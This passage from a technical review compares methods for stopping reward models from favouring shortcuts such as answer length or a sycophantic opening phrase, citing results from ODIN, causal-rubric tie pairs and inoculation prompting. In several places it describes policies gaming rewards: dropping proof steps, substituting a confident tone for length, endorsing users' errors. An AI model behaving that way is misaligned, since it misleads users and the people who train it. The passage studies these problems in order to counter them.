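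- An adversary tries to predict the same choice from φ_V, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent it.
- A decoder has to rebuild the language model's original vector from both parts together.
- An information penalty pulls each part towards a standard bell curve, so that storing anything has a cost.

Here the adversary removes information about Y from the unused part, φ_V, rather than information about V from the used part, φ_Y. In theory, this gives little protection against a strong shortcut. If longer responses usually win, length helps predict the choice, so the adversary removes length information from φ_V while the preference loss encourages it in φ_Y. Only the information penalty on φ_Y discourages encoding length there.

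The experimental results were better than this argument suggests. To imitate sycophancy, Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, and before a randomly chosen 30% of all responses in testing. The table shows how many pairs each reward model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Same source as training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
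| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Binned MMD | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| One part with an information penalty | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| Two parts, full method | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Two parts, no information penalties | 46.0% | 48.0% |

The ordinary model had scored 70.6% on pairs from the same source when trained and tested without the phrase. In 42% of the test pairs, only one response contains the phrase. A model that always chose that response would get half of those pairs right and score about 62% overall, so the ordinary model relied almost completely on the phrase. An information penalty on a single undivided representation recovered 7.6 of the 11.4 percentage points lost, and the full method recovered all of them.

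It is unclear why the split helps. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant factors can be recovered, but the proof assumes data from several environments, with φ_Y distributed identically in each. Their training uses no environment labels, and nothing in the objective enforces identical distributions. The phrase is also a fixed opening, so the test does not show whether the reward model would favour a response that endorses a user's error.

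To measure length dependence, the researchers grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and took the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for the full method, 0.09 for the binned MMD, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for the single part. Here the other reward models tended to penalise longer solutions rather than favour them. The reward still depended on correctness, the intended feature. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, the reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model.

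### When hard questions need long answers

A proof or a medical explanation may need to be long. Suppose there are 200 questions, half easy and half hard, each with one good and one bad answer. Length is unrelated to quality on the easy questions, but most good answers to the hard ones are long because they need several steps.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers to easy questions | 50 | 50 |
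| Bad answers to easy questions | 50 | 50 |
| Good answers to hard questions | 90 | 10 |
| Bad answers to hard questions | 10 | 90 |

Of the 200 long answers, 140 are good, compared with 60 of the 200 short ones. A reward that measures quality perfectly therefore violates overall independence. By the same calculation as for the birds, a reward that satisfies the constraint can correctly classify at most 80% of the answers as good or bad.

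The effect on the policy may be worse. Let the reward be *a* × quality + *b* × length, with both features coded as +1 or −1. Average quality is 0.4 among long answers and −0.4 among short ones, so equal average rewards require 0.8*a* + 2*b* = 0, or *b* = −0.4*a*. Shortening a long answer then raises the reward by 0.8*a*, while turning a good answer into a bad one lowers it by 2*a*. Shortening therefore increases the reward whenever it reduces quality by less than 40% of the difference between good and bad. For example, the policy might drop a difficult step from a proof.

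Label-conditional independence avoids this as long as the label records quality, because all good answers then receive the same reward whatever their length. But annotators' choices don't depend only on quality. Among the 100 easy pairs, about 25 have a short good answer and a long bad one. Suppose annotators choose the long bad answer in 10 of these and the good answer in every other pair. All 40 short chosen answers are then good, but only 50 of the 60 long ones are. A reward that measures quality is therefore higher on average for the short chosen answers, and the conditional penalty penalises this difference. For these easy pairs, overall independence is the right constraint.

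The right constraint therefore depends on whether annotators prefer longer answers or the questions need them. Ordinary preference data probably contain both effects, in which case neither constraint fits. Comparing only answers to hard questions doesn't help, because length and quality are correlated there too. A better approach is to compare answers of equal quality, judged by something other than the annotators' choice. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for grade-school mathematics, where correctness is easy to establish. It aims to remove reward differences due to length when correctness is fixed, rather than make reward unrelated to length everywhere. A language model wrote longer versions of correct answers, producing matched pairs that differ only in padding.

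### Did anyone measure the loss?

The main comparisons in *ODIN* and in Wang and colleagues' work average over all prompts, so a policy that improved on easy questions and got worse on hard ones could still do better overall. The drop in accuracy on film reviews shows that a penalty can suppress the intended feature, but that experiment did not involve length.

Yang and colleagues' method raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 75.5% to 81.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but lowered it from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, a harder set. One would expect this pattern if the method had removed useful length information. However, the policy trained with the new reward model solved 56.1% of MATH problems, compared with 50.1% for the policy trained with the ordinary model, so the drop in ranking accuracy did no visible harm.

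Other results come from much milder corrections. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. The policy maintained its reasoning and knowledge, but so small a change gives little evidence of what harm removing the correlation entirely would do.

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can reduce accuracy. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward that subtracted λ for every 100 tokens, using λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the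 change. They applied the penalty during reinforcement learning, not while training the reward model, but a reward model with a built-in length penalty would put similar pressure on the policy.

They call this *bias substitution*. When length no longer raises the reward, the policy shifts to another feature that does, such as a confident tone. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward is known, because reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those responses. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside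 correctness.

### Pairs that should tie

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add training examples instead of a penalty. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. These pairs show the reward model what to respond to. To show it what to ignore, the researchers place two existing answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair receives the label "tie" and the loss

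−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. (Their printed objective subtracts this term, which would push the rewards apart. The accompanying text makes clear that they meant to add it.)

This is the usual log-loss with a target of one half. For small Δ it is approximately ln 2 + Δ²/8, and the Δ²/8 term is half the variance penalty on a matched pair. Tied examples therefore act much like a penalty on pairs, but don't require anyone to specify the shortcut. They also allow the model to reward answers that need to be long, because a long and a short answer have to tie only when both are off topic. However, a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still favour it in relevant ones.

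On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B improved from 81.2% to 87.8%, while an earlier augmentation method reached 82.5%. Most of the gain came from safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%). Every version with tied pairs was more robust than the version with quality pairs alone, which suggests that teaching a model what matters does not by itself teach it what to ignore. A penalty only specifies what to ignore, so it does not teach the model what matters. The study did not include an MMD penalty, so it cannot show which approach is better for the same effort.

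### Naming the shortcut in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changes only the instructions. It fine-tunes language models on flawed examples, with a request for the flaw added to each training prompt, and leaves the request out when the models are used. This probably works because the prompt already accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so training has less need to build it into the weights. ODIN's length score serves a similar purpose by capturing the shortcut in a component that developers can later remove.

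In one experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 in training, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The added instruction stated that reviews in the ambience category have higher sentiment. On test data with the link reversed, the best wording of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Reweighting the four combinations of ambience (mentioned or not) and sentiment (high or low) would have been impossible, because two of them never occur in the training data. Instead, the missing information came from the model's ability to understand a sentence about the shortcut.

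In the sycophancy experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2B on problems about common divisors in which the user's proposed solution was always right, then measured how often it endorsed wrong ones. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Asking the model to praise the user mostly failed to reduce sycophancy.

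A developer can screen wordings before training by checking how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In four settings, the strength of this effect correlated with the wording's later success, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, but the check failed for a base model that did not follow instructions. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of six models also became more willing to misbehave on request.

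Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reward models, and did not compare their method with an independence penalty. Their results still provide a simple baseline for fine-tuning on fixed examples. If someone can describe the shortcut in a sentence, a penalty that needs a label for every example should have to outperform adding that sentence to the prompt.
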